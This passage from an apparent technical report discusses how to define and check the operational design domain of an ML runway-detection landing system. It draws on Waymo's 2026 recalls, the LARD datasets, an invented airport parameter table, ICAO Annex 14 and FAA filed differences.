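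The DMV left the mapped area unchanged but barred the cars from freeways. This restriction was broad, since it also covered the many miles of freeway with no construction. A narrower rule against driving in construction zones would have required either that the cars recognise those zones, which they had repeatedly failed to do, or that they have reliable data about closures. The department can also set limits on location, speed, weather conditions and fleet size, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

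In an earlier incident, on 20 April, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, Texas. In May the company recalled about 3,800 cars because they could enter flooded roads with higher speed limits. Waymo's California domain includes "all rain", but driving through rain and recognising a road that is impassable because of flooding are different tasks, so a single class for rain was too coarse.

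Neither problem contradicts Waymo's overall safety record. Sataua reports that the company counts 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. An average over that many miles is weak evidence of how the system handles a rare attribute, just as a good average over 40 airports is weak evidence of performance on runways beside canals.

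Something similar could happen at Dunmarrow if workers resurfaced the first 200 metres of runway 24 and painted a temporary threshold farther along. Either form of domain would still include the runway until somebody updated the list or the database. Airports normally announce such work in notices to pilots, so an applicant could have the membership test check those notices as well as the permanent records.

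### Whether anyone can finish the list of attributes

Koopman and Fratrik, in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, explain why attribute lists are hard to complete. Engineers cannot trace a learned component's requirements to tests in the usual way, so the training data and tests must at least cover every relevant condition, which requires a list of those conditions. US federal guidance from 2017 named road types, geography, speed and weather, followed by "other domain constraints". In Koopman and Fratrik's experience with a variety of vehicle projects, these other constraints are numerous and hard to list.

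Their own list runs for several pages and includes road camber, glare, electromagnetic interference, blue stop signs, funeral processions, insects smashed on a sensor, and traffic rules for hurricane evacuations. They call it "almost certainly incomplete". The items also combine, and some combinations may be dangerous even if engineers have dealt with each item separately. Even unlikely combinations matter, because a large fleet will often meet unlikely situations.

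This argument rests on experience, so it cannot prove that a list for a narrower task would also be incomplete. Koopman and Fratrik note that a vehicle with a limited domain can ignore many of the items. Ryan and McDermid (2024) also point out, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, that these descriptions depend on human understanding of how conditions vary. A neural network may react to differences that people would not think to write down. Researchers have not settled how to deal with this. *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (2025), a survey of the field, finds many open challenges and few established methods.

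Waymo's problems in 2026 had a different cause. Koopman and Fratrik had listed both construction zones and floods years earlier, so the industry knew about them. A complete list would have kept the cars out of the closed lanes only if somebody had also made sure that the cars recognised a closure.

A mapped area lets a company test its cars on the roads where they will drive, so they meet the local attributes without anybody having to list them all. But those attributes still affect the system, and because nobody has written them down, nobody notices when they change. Koopman and Fratrik's list includes the freshness of map data for this reason, and they point out that some vehicle has to be the first to meet an obstacle that is not on the map. Unwritten attributes also make it harder to expand, because a company that has recorded only a map cannot tell what is new about another region. *ODD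 Change Management*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, notes that a new region may share many aspects with the old one and still add new ones.

A list of approved airports has a real advantage for fixed features such as the canal at Dunmarrow, because any test at the airport includes them. This advantage does not reliably extend to temporary conditions such as resurfacing, standing water and snow, because a test campaign may miss them all. Whether the domain is stated as a list or as parameters, an applicant needs written conditions for these and a way to find out when a condition no longer holds.

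### How far the comparison carries over to runways

Attributes should work better for runways than for city streets. The world has tens of millions of kilometres of road but only tens of thousands of runways. Surveyors measure runways, and states publish their widths, lengths and approach slopes. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, sets international standards for their markings and lighting. In this respect runways resemble the motorways in UN Regulation 157, which a few attributes describe well because engineers built them to common rules.

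However, the small number of runways makes a list more practical. A landing-system company could conceivably approve several hundred runways one by one, which a robotaxi company cannot do for every street in a city. The small number also limits the evidence for a parametric domain, because a test campaign at 40 airports covers only 40 sets of surroundings, while a test car may pass thousands of junctions in 25,000 miles and encounter most kinds many times.

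The standards also specify much less about the surroundings than about the runway. Regulation 157 partly avoids this problem by requiring a physical barrier that keeps crossing traffic away from the car, but an airport cannot use a barrier to keep the canal out of the camera's view.

Automated cars and aircraft differ most in what they can do after leaving their domain. Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle should detect that it has left and then hand control to a driver or reach a state of minimum risk, which for a robotaxi usually means stopping somewhere safe. An aircraft on final approach cannot stop. It can go around, which means climbing away to try again or land elsewhere, but someone or something has to decide in time. At 65 metres per second, an aircraft reaches the runway in about 92 seconds from 6 kilometres away and in about 4 seconds from 280 metres. If the model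 has identified the canal as a runway with high confidence, the system may give no sign that a go-around is necessary. The Waymo cars had the same difficulty, because they could not avoid a closure they had failed to recognise.

Driving companies can also find missing parameters through errors in service. Waymo's cars entered work zones more than a dozen times before the June recall, and the company could correct the software afterwards. Repeated errors in service would be unacceptable for a landing system, because it can contribute to Hazardous failures. An applicant has to find the missing parameters in testing, with far fewer landings than Waymo has rides.

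Aviation has more time than automated driving to check operating conditions. A robotaxi meets new road conditions every few seconds, while an aircraft's crew normally knows the destination before take-off. An airline can check the runway width, markings, slope and current notices for Dunmarrow and decide hours ahead whether the crew may use the system there. Only conditions that change during the flight, such as low sun or a wet, dark runway, have to be checked on approach. The reliability of the early check depends on the parameters and airport records it uses.

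## Writing the airport parameters and a membership test

An applicant can start from the domains behind the two LARD datasets, which anyone can read in full. Both domains define the aircraft's position in detail but contain very little about the airport.

### The two LARD domains

Ducoffe and colleagues released the first version of LARD in 2023, and Bougacha and colleagues released LARD 2.0 in March 2026. Each domain combines an approach cone with a few conditions on the runway and the weather. The cone limits the aircraft's distance and its vertical and lateral angles from the runway. It also limits the aircraft's attitude, which consists of yaw (where the nose points relative to the runway), roll (the tilt of the wings) and pitch (nose up or down).

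| Condition | LARD (2023) | LARD 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) from the aiming point | 280 m to 6 km from the landing threshold |
| Vertical angle | 2.2 to 3.8 degrees | 1.8 to 5.2 degrees |
| Lateral angle | Up to 4 degrees either side | Up to 3 degrees either side |
| Yaw | Up to 10 degrees | Up to 24 degrees; 18.5 within 2.5 km |
| Roll | Up to 10 degrees | Up to 30 degrees; 15 within 4.5 km; 10 within 2.5 km |
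| Pitch | 8 degrees down to level | 15 degrees down to 5 degrees up |
| Markings | A piano (threshold stripes) | A piano |
| Weather and light | Clear daylight | Clear daylight |
| Number of runways | The aircraft is in the cone of only one | Any number |

The LARD 2.0 cone has a narrower lateral angle than version 1's, but its vertical range is more than twice as wide, so it includes approaches that were too steep for version 1. Bougacha and colleagues describe the cone as tighter, which is true only of the lateral angle.

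The single-runway limit in version 1 allows other runways in the picture, as long as the aircraft is inside the cone of only one. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, explain that a detector can find two parallel runways but can hardly tell which one the crew intends to use. Whether an image meets this limit depends on the aircraft's position as well as the airport. If two runways lie side by side 300 metres apart, an aircraft lined up with one is also within 4 degrees of the other until it is about 4.3 kilometres away, so only the part of the approach closer than that is inside the domain. Bougacha and colleagues dropped the limit because airports with two or more runways handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic.

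Neither domain limits the runway's width, length, surface or surroundings. Ducoffe and colleagues note that their airports vary in all of these but don't specify which values are allowed. Bougacha and colleagues started with the 300 busiest airports and chose 260 of them, with about 980 runways, based on image quality. LARD 2.0 therefore defines the aircraft's position by parameters but its airports, in effect, by a list.

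The team also filtered the pictures after choosing the airports. Thirty pictures of each runway from each of five image sources would have made about 147,000, but only about 110,000 passed the quality checks. The team rejected pictures with badly degraded markings, for example, and pictures in which the camera was inside a hillside or below ground in the terrain model. The checks probably removed more pictures from approaches over high ground than from others, although the written domain has no limit on terrain.

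### How sharp the position limits are

The detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained only on in-domain runways still found more than half of the runways just outside the domain. A runway counted as just outside if the aircraft exceeded at least one limit of its cone but stayed within twice the limits. Another detector, trained with such runways included as targets, found 7,808 of the 8,178, about 95 per cent.

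On the strict domain, this detector's mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that rises with correct detections and falls with false ones) was 0.63, compared with 0.70 for the detector trained only on in-domain runways. The scoring probably explains most of the difference, because it counts a correctly located runway just outside the domain as a false detection. Under a modified score that can count those runways as correct, the two detectors were almost level, at 0.70 and 0.69. Training somewhat beyond the written limits therefore seems to do little harm to detection inside them, which supports giving the model a wider range of viewing angles than the system's range of slopes, as in the Dunmarrow example.

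The experiment concerns only the aircraft's position and attitude. No runway counted as outside the domain because of its width, markings or surroundings, so the 95 per cent figure is no evidence that a model trained on runways 45 metres wide would work on one 25 metres wide. The evidence is weak even for steep approaches, because the researchers always placed the camera within the cone of one target runway, and most of the runways just outside the domain were therefore probably beside the target.

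Writing down a domain also does not guarantee that the data fall inside it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (April 2026) checked 12,212 LARD training images against a stated domain based on version 1 and found that 7,868, about 64 per cent, were inside. The true share could be lower, because the researchers could check only the approach cone, as the dataset does not record weather or lighting for each image.

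The way Ducoffe and colleagues generated the images may explain the result. They added random noise to the middle of each parameter's range, which sometimes produces values outside the range. If each of the six parameters independently has a 93 per cent chance of being in range, all six are in range in only about 65 per cent of images (0.93⁶). The same arithmetic applies to airport parameters, so an applicant should test every airport in the dataset against the finished domain, even if the team collected the data with that domain in mind.

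Another weakness of the domain that Dario and colleagues used is its incomplete list of required markings, "distinctive markings (piano, centreline, ...)". Two reviewers could disagree about whether a runway with a piano and a centreline but no aiming-point markings is in the domain. For a usable membership test, the parameter has to name every required marking.

### Turning the domain into data requirements

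Cappi and colleagues, who include several of LARD's creators, derived image requirements from a system's domain. They started with the approach cone. To simplify the detector's task, they then required a piano, a single runway and an unobstructed view of it. Later they restricted the domain to clear daylight because their image tool, Google Earth Studio, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. They sent these restrictions back to the system level, where somebody has to accept that the function will not be available in fog. Letting a tool narrow the domain in this way is reasonable as long as the team changes the written domain to match.

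The domain for the detector was then still "the infinite set of all images that could be seen during a landing", which nobody can check. To make it usable, Cappi and colleagues calculate where the runway can appear in the picture, using the approach cone and the camera's focal length. They also ask experts which visible features, or concepts, a person would use to recognise a runway, and rank them:

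- Primary concepts are essential. They include the runway's four-sided shape, a clear edge between it and the ground, and the main markings.
- Secondary concepts help but may be absent, such as a control tower, parallel taxiways or tyre marks.
- Tertiary concepts should make no difference. They include the colour of the vegetation and the presence of buildings, mountains or water.
- Quaternary concepts indicate that the object is something else. Cars and a central divider, for example, suggest a motorway.

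The canal at Dunmarrow is a tertiary concept, so Cappi and colleagues would not exclude the airport because of it. If an explanation method showed that the model used the canal to find the runway, they would call this a bias and try to remove it by changing the training data or retraining. The applicant can therefore either exclude canals from the domain or keep Dunmarrow and show that the model ignores canals.

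A model could also do worse at Dunmarrow if it had learned to depend on secondary concepts such as a parallel taxiway or tyre marks. A quiet airport may have no parallel taxiway and few tyre marks, even though all the required markings are present. From a few kilometres away, the piano and runway number may be too small to see, and Cappi and colleagues suggest that a person may then rely partly on the tower and the airport as a whole.

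Cappi and colleagues then set four kinds of data quality requirement: suitability of the source, completeness, representativeness and accuracy. Here is how an applicant might apply them to runway width:

- Suitability: the image source shows the edges of narrow runways as sharply as the aircraft's camera does.
- Completeness: the data include runways from all parts of the range from 30 to 60 metres.
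- Representativeness: the share of narrow runways matches a stated target.
- Accuracy: each recorded width is correct to within one metre.

Cappi and colleagues checked LARD's airports in less detail. They present a world map of the airports and describe the variety of surfaces, widths and landscapes, but their numerical comparisons cover the runway's position, shape and size in the picture and its distance from the aircraft. They also assume that the test set represents the domain faithfully and compare the training set with it. An applicant with a parametric domain would have to justify that assumption, because the test airports may differ from the other airports that qualify.

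### A table of airport parameters

In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center describe how to derive such parameters. The developer selects the entries in the system's OD that matter to the learned component, then translates them into what the component perceives. In the worked example, a collision-avoidance system, the aircraft's absolute altitude becomes its altitude relative to the other aircraft. For runway perception, the published approach slope similarly becomes a viewing angle. The developer then adds sensor effects and concepts like those of Cappi and colleagues, and searches standards and existing datasets for anything missing. Finally, experts review the result. Because every entry has a known origin, the method helps with EASA's objective DA-03, which requires parameters that trace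 to the OD.

Werner and colleagues record the result in a table. Each row marks a condition as included or excluded and gives its value, unit, distribution and the sensor that measures it. An airport parameter usually comes from a document rather than a sensor, so the table below instead lists the record and the people who can verify it. The domain in the table is invented. It keeps the width and surface limits from the Dunmarrow example, but its slope limits come from LARD 2.0's vertical range, narrowed by half a degree at each end to allow for aircraft that stray from the path.

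| Parameter | Allowed values | Record | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach slope | 2.3 to 4.7 degrees | Instrument approach chart | Anyone with the current chart |
| Width | 30 to 60 m | Official runway data | Anyone with the data; a surveyor in doubtful cases |
| Length | At least 1,200 m available for landing | Official declared distances | Anyone with the data |
| Surface | Asphalt or concrete | Official runway data | Anyone with the data; the airport can confirm recent repairs |
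| Lighting type | Any, in daylight | Official lighting data | Anyone with the data |
| Marking scheme | Piano, runway number, centreline and aiming-point markings | Official description and a recent aerial photograph | The airport, or anyone with the photograph |
| Surroundings | No straight feature longer than 500 m that lies within 300 m of the runway and within 10 degrees of its direction, except the airport's own runways and taxiways | Aerial photographs and maps | Two trained people working separately |

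An applicant who enters "any" for lighting is claiming that the system works whatever lighting the runway has. Approach lights stand on the ground or on frames in front of the threshold, where the camera can see them by day, so the applicant needs images of runways with different lighting systems, including none. In Werner and colleagues' format, a developer who leaves out an attribute assumes that it has no effect and has to validate that assumption later. Writing "any" explicitly makes the assumption harder to forget.

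### Values from official publications

An applicant can look up slope, width, length, surface and lighting in the Aeronautical Information Publication (AIP), each state's official manual on its airports and airspace. AIPs follow a common layout, so a program that reads the right fields could test thousands of runways.

Two of these fields are easy to misread. The slope column in the UK AIP (2016) entry for Manchester gives the tilt of the pavement, while the approach slope is on a separate chart. The tilt may deserve its own row, since a runway that rises by 1 per cent is tilted about 0.6 degrees towards an approaching camera and looks as it would from a steeper approach. Length is also ambiguous. Manchester's runway 05L had 3,014 metres available for the take-off run but only 2,587 metres for landing. A gap like this usually means that the landing threshold is some way along the pavement,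 so a program that assumed it was at the end would compute the wrong position for the piano markings.

The values also change. For example, one amendment to the UK Military AIP lists revised runway characteristics for Brize Norton. States publish most such changes on a fixed 28-day cycle, and airports submit them well in advance. London City Airport had to submit the details of a new approach by 23 October 2026 because it hoped to open the approach on 21 January 2027. An applicant can therefore rerun the membership test each cycle and usually learn of a permanent change before it takes effect. Each result should include the date of the airport record used.

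Markings are harder to check because an official description may not record that the paint has worn away or that a contractor has moved a line. A recent photograph can show the current markings, and checking for a piano (the stripes at the runway threshold) takes little judgement. Bougacha and colleagues had people review an overhead picture of each runway end and discard those without a visible runway or the necessary threshold markings.

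### Surroundings

No official publication has an entry for the surroundings that matter to runway perception. AIPs list obstacles because aircraft could hit them, so a canal would not be listed as one. The applicant has to define the parameter and find its values in photographs and maps.

The rule in the table began as "no long straight feature parallel to the runway". That wording would exclude almost every large airport, because taxiways usually fit this description, so the rule now exempts the airport's own runways and taxiways. A model might still mistake a taxiway for a runway, but data from large airports contain so many taxiways that the team has a good chance of noticing the error. The rule excludes Dunmarrow because the canal is 200 metres away.

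The three numbers in the rule are guesses. If the canal were 310 metres away, Dunmarrow would pass, but there is no evidence that the canal would cause a model fewer errors at that distance. To choose better numbers, the applicant would need to know how such features affect the model's output at different distances. Two trained people can at least apply a numerical rule consistently, which would be difficult with a phrase such as "uncluttered surroundings". If they often disagree, the applicant should rewrite the rule before using it.

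The rule also covers only one kind of feature. A beach, a row of greenhouses or a solar farm might cause model errors in some other way, and each would need its own definition. Writing "any" for surroundings, as the LARD domains do in effect, avoids these definitions but relies on the background not affecting the model's output.

### Two real runways

An approach passes the membership test if the runway meets the condition in every row of the table, and fails if it violates any of them. If a record is missing or out of date and the runway violates no other condition, the result is unknown, and a cautious applicant treats the approach as outside the domain. The test covers only the airport, so the aircraft's position and attitude need a check in flight. Dario and colleagues propose one that compares values from satellite navigation and motion sensors with the approach cone.

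Runway 14R at Toulouse-Blagnac in southern France appears in the sample scenario file that Bougacha and colleagues published. It has piano markings, a hard surface, a length of 3,500 metres, a width of 45 metres and the usual approach slope of 3 degrees, so in clear daylight it meets LARD 2.0's written conditions. It also passes every row of the invented table except surroundings, which two people would have to judge from aerial photographs. Under version 1 of LARD, the parallel runway next to it could have put part of the approach outside the domain.

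London City Airport's runway fails the membership test on approach slope and surroundings. The airport's *Introduction of RNP AR Procedures at EGLC* (2025) reproduces the official UK charts, which give a slope of 5.5 degrees in both directions. The steep path keeps aircraft clear of tall buildings, particularly to the west. The runway fails on surroundings because it lies between two long docks whose straight sides run parallel to it. Its concrete and asphalt surface is acceptable. Boeing lists the runway as 1,508 metres long and 30 metres wide, which is exactly the lower limit for width.

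The slope of 5.5 degrees is above the table's limit of 4.7 and LARD 2.0's limit of 5.2, but these figures are not quite comparable. Bougacha and colleagues measure the vertical angle from a point 305 metres past the threshold, and London City's path reaches the ground before that point. London City Airport's *Introduction of RNP-AR Procedures at EGLC* (2026) gives the path's altitude as 640 feet one nautical mile out and 1,225 feet at two. Continuing that line to the threshold gives a height of about 11 metres above the runway, so the path would meet the ground about 114 metres past it.

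At D metres from the threshold, the angle that LARD 2.0 would record is therefore arctan((11 + 0.0963D) / (D + 305)). This is 5.3 degrees at 6 kilometres and falls below the cone's upper limit of 5.2 degrees at about 3.2 kilometres. London City still fails, because even an aircraft exactly on the path is outside the cone for about half of the approach. However, a similar path with a published slope of 5.3 degrees would stay inside the cone all the way down, even though its slope is above the limit. Near a limit, the test has to calculate the viewing angle instead of using the published slope.

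Because London City fails the test, the applicant makes no claim about it. The model might still work there, since the 5.5-degree slope is within the band just outside LARD 2.0's domain. The steeper slope also puts the camera higher, which offsets most of the effect of the shorter runway on its height in the image. A runway of length L, seen from a height h and a distance d, is about fhL/(d(d + L)) pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With LARD 2.0's camera at 6 kilometres, Toulouse's runway is about 18 pixels tall and London City's is about 17. Their widths differ more, with Toulouse's at nearly 7 pixels and London City's at just over 4. A model could therefore have more trouble detecting London City's runway because it is narrow, even though it is the steep slope that puts it outside LARD 2.0's domain.

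In July 2026, London City Airport asked the UK Civil Aviation Authority for permission to add a 4.49-degree approach in each direction, mainly for the Airbus A320neo, which cannot fly an approach steeper than 4.5 degrees. Other aircraft would keep using the existing path, so the same runway would have one approach within the table's slope limits and another outside them. The membership test should therefore apply to a particular approach to a particular runway. An entry of just "London City" in an approved-airport list would also fail to distinguish the two approaches.

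### Limits that depend on each other

Suppose tests show that the model handles narrow runways and steep approaches, but not both together. The applicant might then allow approach slopes above 3.5 degrees only for runways at least 45 metres wide. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their table cannot express a condition that links several parameters. Separate rows for "30 to 60 metres" and "2.3 to 4.7 degrees" would admit a 4.5-degree approach to a runway 30 metres wide. The applicant could write two tables, one for ordinary slopes and one for steep ones, and accept any approach that passes either. With several linked conditions, the number of tables would grow quickly.

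*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) builds the domain from data already collected instead of written ranges. For an airport domain, each tested airport would become an anchor point. Each anchor would give a new airport a score, close to 1 if the two airports' parameter values were nearly the same and close to 0 if they were very different. The method combines the scores as α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ), and the new airport is inside the domain if α reaches a chosen threshold. If two tested airports each gave Dunmarrow a score of 0.5, the combined score would be 0.75. Dunmarrow would then pass a threshold of 0.7, but it would fail with only one of those airports as an anchor.

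This approach handles linked parameters automatically, because a narrow runway with a steep approach scores well only if the team has tested something similar. However, the method assumes continuous parameters, which suits width and slope but not marking schemes. An airline can check a limit of 4.7 degrees by reading a chart, but it could not check this score that way. Like a table of ranges, the score also leaves out any feature that nobody has recorded, such as the canal.

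## Defining the domain by ICAO Annex 14 and filed differences

An applicant could try to replace the table of airport parameters with a single condition, that the model works at any runway that conforms to Annex 14. This annex to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, covers airport design and operation, and ICAO maintains it for 193 member states. The condition would be about the shortest possible parametric domain, and it would meet EASA's wish for definitions taken from industry standards. Whether this works depends on how much the annex specifies about a runway's appearance and how closely real runways follow it.

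### Standards and recommended practices

ICAO's *Annex 14 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022), whose latest amendment took effect in November 2025, contains standards, worded with "shall", and recommended practices, worded with "should". States undertake to follow the standards and must notify ICAO if they cannot. They undertake only to try to follow the recommended practices.

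The markings a camera can see depend partly on the runway's surface and how pilots approach it. Under the standards, every paved runway must have a number, a centreline and a threshold marking (the piano). Most paved runways with instrument approaches must also have aiming-point markings, which are two painted rectangles. On paved runways that pilots approach by eye, ICAO doesn't require aiming-point markings, and recommends them only on runways for larger aircraft where the aiming point should be more conspicuous. On unpaved runways, it recommends the threshold marking but doesn't require it.

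If pilots approach Dunmarrow 24 by eye, the runway can therefore meet every standard but lack aiming-point markings, and so fail the marking row of the table. An applicant who writes "conforms to Annex 14" has to say whether the recommended practices count. Counting them would exclude many runways, and conformity would be hard to check because states don't have to report ignoring a recommendation.

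Some standards also depend on judgement. ICAO requires white stripes along the sides of a paved runway if its edges lack contrast with the ground beside them. Dunmarrow's dark asphalt on dark peat may need them, but the rule sets no contrast value, and the state decides. Two states could decide differently about identical runways, and a model might detect one much more easily than the other.

Annex 14 applies to airports open to public use, except stolports, which serve aircraft that need only a short runway. States must certify airports used for international flights, but the annex only recommends that they certify other public airports, so a small domestic airport such as Dunmarrow may not have a certificate. A certificate means that the airport met the specifications when the authority issued the certificate.

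### Markings that depend on the type and width of the runway

Many of the rules use the aerodrome reference code, a number from 1 to 4 and a letter from A to F. The number comes from the runway length that the most demanding aircraft needs for take-off under standard conditions. Code 1 means less than 800 metres, and code 4 means 1,800 metres or more. The letter comes from the largest wingspan, so a runway with code 4E is meant for aircraft with wingspans from 52 metres up to 65 metres.

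The code number describes the aircraft. ICAO warns that it is not intended to determine the runway's actual length, which also depends on factors such as altitude and temperature. An applicant who writes "code 3 or 4" has therefore not set a minimum runway length, so the length row has to stay in the table.

Markings also depend on the type of approach. Centreline stripes must be at least 90 centimetres wide on runways for landings in the poorest visibility, but only 30 centimetres on runways that pilots approach by eye. Touchdown zone markings, further pairs of painted bars along the runway, are required only on paved runways with precision approaches and a code number of 2 or higher.

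The number of stripes in the piano depends on the runway's width:

| Runway width | Number of stripes |
|---|---|
| 18 m | 4 |
| 23 m | 6 |
| 30 m | 8 |
| 45 m | 12 |
| 60 m | 16 |

Each stripe is at least 30 metres long and about 1.8 metres wide. The gaps are also about 1.8 metres wide, except the middle one, which is twice that. At Dunmarrow, eight stripes take up 14.4 metres, six ordinary gaps 10.8 metres and the double gap 3.6 metres. The total is 28.8 metres, which leaves 60 centimetres at each edge of a runway 30 metres wide.

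The applicant can easily check the airport records with this rule. If a database lists Dunmarrow 24 as 45 metres wide but an aerial photograph shows eight stripes, either the width is wrong or the paint does not follow the usual pattern. Both possibilities deserve attention because an error in width causes an error in the calculated distance.

The check is not conclusive, because the annex permits an alternative. On a runway at least 45 metres wide without a precision approach, the runway number may be placed between two groups of stripes, with as few as three in each group. One runway can therefore have 12 stripes and another of the same width only 6, and both conform. With LARD 2.0's camera, one stripe is less than a pixel wide until the aircraft is within about 1.6 kilometres, so the choice of pattern probably has little effect on the first detection. It could have more effect on a network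 that locates the runway's corners at close range.

Stripe length can vary too, since ICAO sets only a minimum. American stripes are normally 45.7 metres long. From 280 metres before the threshold on a 3-degree approach, they appear about 13 pixels tall, while stripes of the minimum length appear about 9. A dataset with only one of these patterns would not cover the domain, even if every runway in it conformed.

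### How states record their departures

Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires a state to notify ICAO when its rules or practices differ from a standard. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 18 to Annex 14, Volume I* (2025), a letter to member states, describes the standards as having "conditional binding force", because a standard binds a state except where the state has filed a difference. For each difference, the state gives the paragraph number, a description, the reasons and any date by which it plans to comply.

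Notifiable differences include rules that are stricter than the annex, rules that pursue the same aim by other means, and weaker or missing rules. Even stricter rules matter to an applicant, because they can lead to unusual markings that a model may not recognise.

States have been able to file differences electronically since 2011, and ICAO counted 188 that had done so by 2024. The system is on a website restricted to member states, so an applicant without access has to use section GEN 1.7 of each state's official manual, the AIP, where states publish their significant differences. States presumably judge significance by what matters to pilots and airlines, so a small difference in the shape of a marking might not appear there.

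Filing is also unreliable. According to the GlobalSpec catalogue entry for ICAO's manual on differences, audits found that more than 70 per cent of states had no effective system for identifying and notifying differences. The entry doesn't date those audits, and electronic filing may have helped since, but in the 2025 letter ICAO still called the timeliness and currency of notifications "not entirely satisfactory". If a state's GEN 1.7 lists no difference on runway markings, the state may follow the annex exactly, or nobody may have compared its rules with the annex.

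### Deviations at individual European airports

In the European Union, an individual airport can also be certified to specifications that differ from the standard ones. Regulation 139/2014 governs airport certification, and EASA publishes the accompanying design specifications, CS-ADR-DSN, which largely follow Annex 14. Each certified airport has a certification basis, the set of specifications that applies to it. The national authority can accept a different solution if the airport shows that the solution is equally safe, and can impose special conditions where the ordinary specifications do not suit the site.

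Until the end of 2024, the regulation also let an authority accept applications that included deviations dating from before it took effect in 2014. The authority records each accepted deviation, with any safety measures and the period of acceptance, in a Deviation Acceptance and Action Document attached to the airport's certificate.

An airport's departures from Annex 14 may not appear among the state's filed differences, since the national rules can match the annex even when one airport does not. Most of these departures probably concern things that are expensive to change, such as the space beside a runway, rather than markings, which are cheap to repaint. An applicant who relies on conformity should still ask the airport or the authority for the documents that record any departures.

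The EU rules apply only to public airports that have commercial flights and a paved instrument runway of at least 800 metres, and a state may exempt those with no more than 10,000 commercial passengers and 850 cargo movements a year. If Dunmarrow is in the EU, it could easily fall outside these rules, and then only national rules would apply to its markings.

### The American aiming point

The United States publishes an unusually long list of differences from Annex 14. For example, the FAA's *GEN 1.7 Differences From ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* states that aiming-point markings begin 306 metres from the threshold on all runways, whereas Annex 14 sets a minimum distance that depends on the length available for landing.

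The entry only summarises the rule in the FAA's circular *Standards for Airport Markings* (2020), which gives a preferred distance of 1,020 feet (311 metres). The filed figure is therefore 5 metres too small.

| Length available for landing | Annex 14 minimum | FAA preferred distance |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 800 m | 150 m | 311 m |
| 800 m to less than 1,200 m | 250 m | 311 m |
| 1,200 m to less than 2,400 m | 300 m | 311 m |
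| 2,400 m or more | 400 m | 311 m |

ICAO sets minimum distances from the threshold, so the American marking position satisfies the annex on all but the longest runways. On a runway as long as Toulouse's, the American markings begin 89 metres closer to the threshold than the annex's minimum.

A long American runway could still conform to Annex 14 if it has lights that show pilots the correct approach slope. For runways with such lights, ICAO makes an exception and calls for the aiming-point markings to begin where that slope starts, and the FAA describes the lights as standing beside those markings. A filed difference concerns a state's general rule and does not establish that any particular runway departs from the annex.

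The difference could matter to a landing system. If its software calculates position from the markings on a long runway, with their start set at 400 metres past the threshold, it would place an aircraft at an American airport 89 metres too close to the threshold. That corresponds to about 4.7 metres of height on a 3-degree approach. The pipeline that Bougacha and colleagues describe calculates position from the runway's corners, so it would avoid this error. Its detector might still perform differently if nearly all its training images came from one side of the Atlantic.

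The circular contains other variations that the filed entry omits. Where two runways cross, an airport may move the markings up to 61 metres in either direction. An instrument runway shorter than 1,280 metres needs aiming-point markings only if it has a precision approach, but the table of airport parameters admits runways with as little as 1,200 metres available for landing. Following the circular is also voluntary, except in projects that use certain federal funds or passenger charges. It is one accepted way, but not the only one, for certified airports to meet their legal requirements.

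The applicant can use these facts to replace "any runway that conforms to Annex 14" with a more specific condition, such as "paved runways painted to Annex 14 (ninth edition, Amendment 18) or the FAA's 2020 circular, with a piano, a runway number, a centreline and aiming-point markings that begin 250 to 450 metres past the threshold". The lower limit is the FAA's preferred distance of 311 metres minus the 61 metres allowed at crossings. The upper limit is a guess, because the annex sets no maximum. The applicant then needs test images of long runways with the aiming-point markings near 311 metres and of others with the markings at 400 metres or more. The condition must also allow two styles of runway number, because American airports paint "9" where the annex requires "09".

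### Old entries and new amendments

Other entries in the American list are out of date. One gives the US standard for the piano as eight stripes, with more allowed on runways wider than 45 metres, and states that the US will comply with the annex after 1 January 2008. The 2020 circular has the same numbers of stripes as the annex, from 4 to 16. An applicant who relied on the filed entry would collect pictures of eight-stripe pianos on runways 45 metres wide, where the current rule requires twelve. Some eight-stripe pianos may remain, but applicants can locate them only from photographs.

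The paragraph numbers have also changed. The FAA files its difference on temporarily displaced thresholds against paragraph 5.2.4.10, but that rule is now 5.2.4.9, and the current annex has no paragraph 5.2.4.10. A program that matched differences to rules by number would find no rule for this one. The part on pilot licences cites a rule from October 2024, so the FAA does revise the document, but it has clearly given the part on runway markings less attention.

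Amendment 18 made one old FAA entry more important. In it, the FAA states that runways without instrument approaches need no piano if they do not serve international flights. The circular adds an exception for runways used by aircraft with high approach speeds. Before the amendment, ICAO did not require a piano on every such runway either, and the FAA's difference was partly from a recommendation. ICAO now requires one on every paved runway, so the difference is from a standard. The piano is also the only marking that LARD 2.0 requires, so this difference matters more for a runway detector than the difference in the position of the aiming point.

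If the applicant defines the domain by Annex 14 "as amended", each amendment can change which runways qualify, without any new tests of the model. If the applicant names one edition, the domain stays fixed, but an airport that repaints its runway to a later edition may no longer qualify. Naming the edition is safer, provided that somebody reviews each amendment and decides whether the model needs more evidence. The same applies to national documents. In June 2025 the FAA's *Errata Sheet for Advisory Circular 150/5340-1M Chg 1, Standards for Airport Markings* (2025) corrected two metric conversions in the circular's drawings, one of which had turned 2 feet into 6 centimetres. A synthetic runway generated with that figure would have had part of a marking at a tenth of its proper size.

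### Rules for airports and the state of one runway

A national standard does not guarantee that every runway's markings meet it. The FAA enforces its standards through certification at American airports with scheduled passenger flights on aircraft with more than nine seats. At other airports, it relies on funding agreements or voluntary action. Most American airports are not federally owned, and the FAA's *AD 1.1*, another part of the American AIP, only encourages them to comply with international standards. A country does not have to file a difference because the threshold markings at one small airport have faded.

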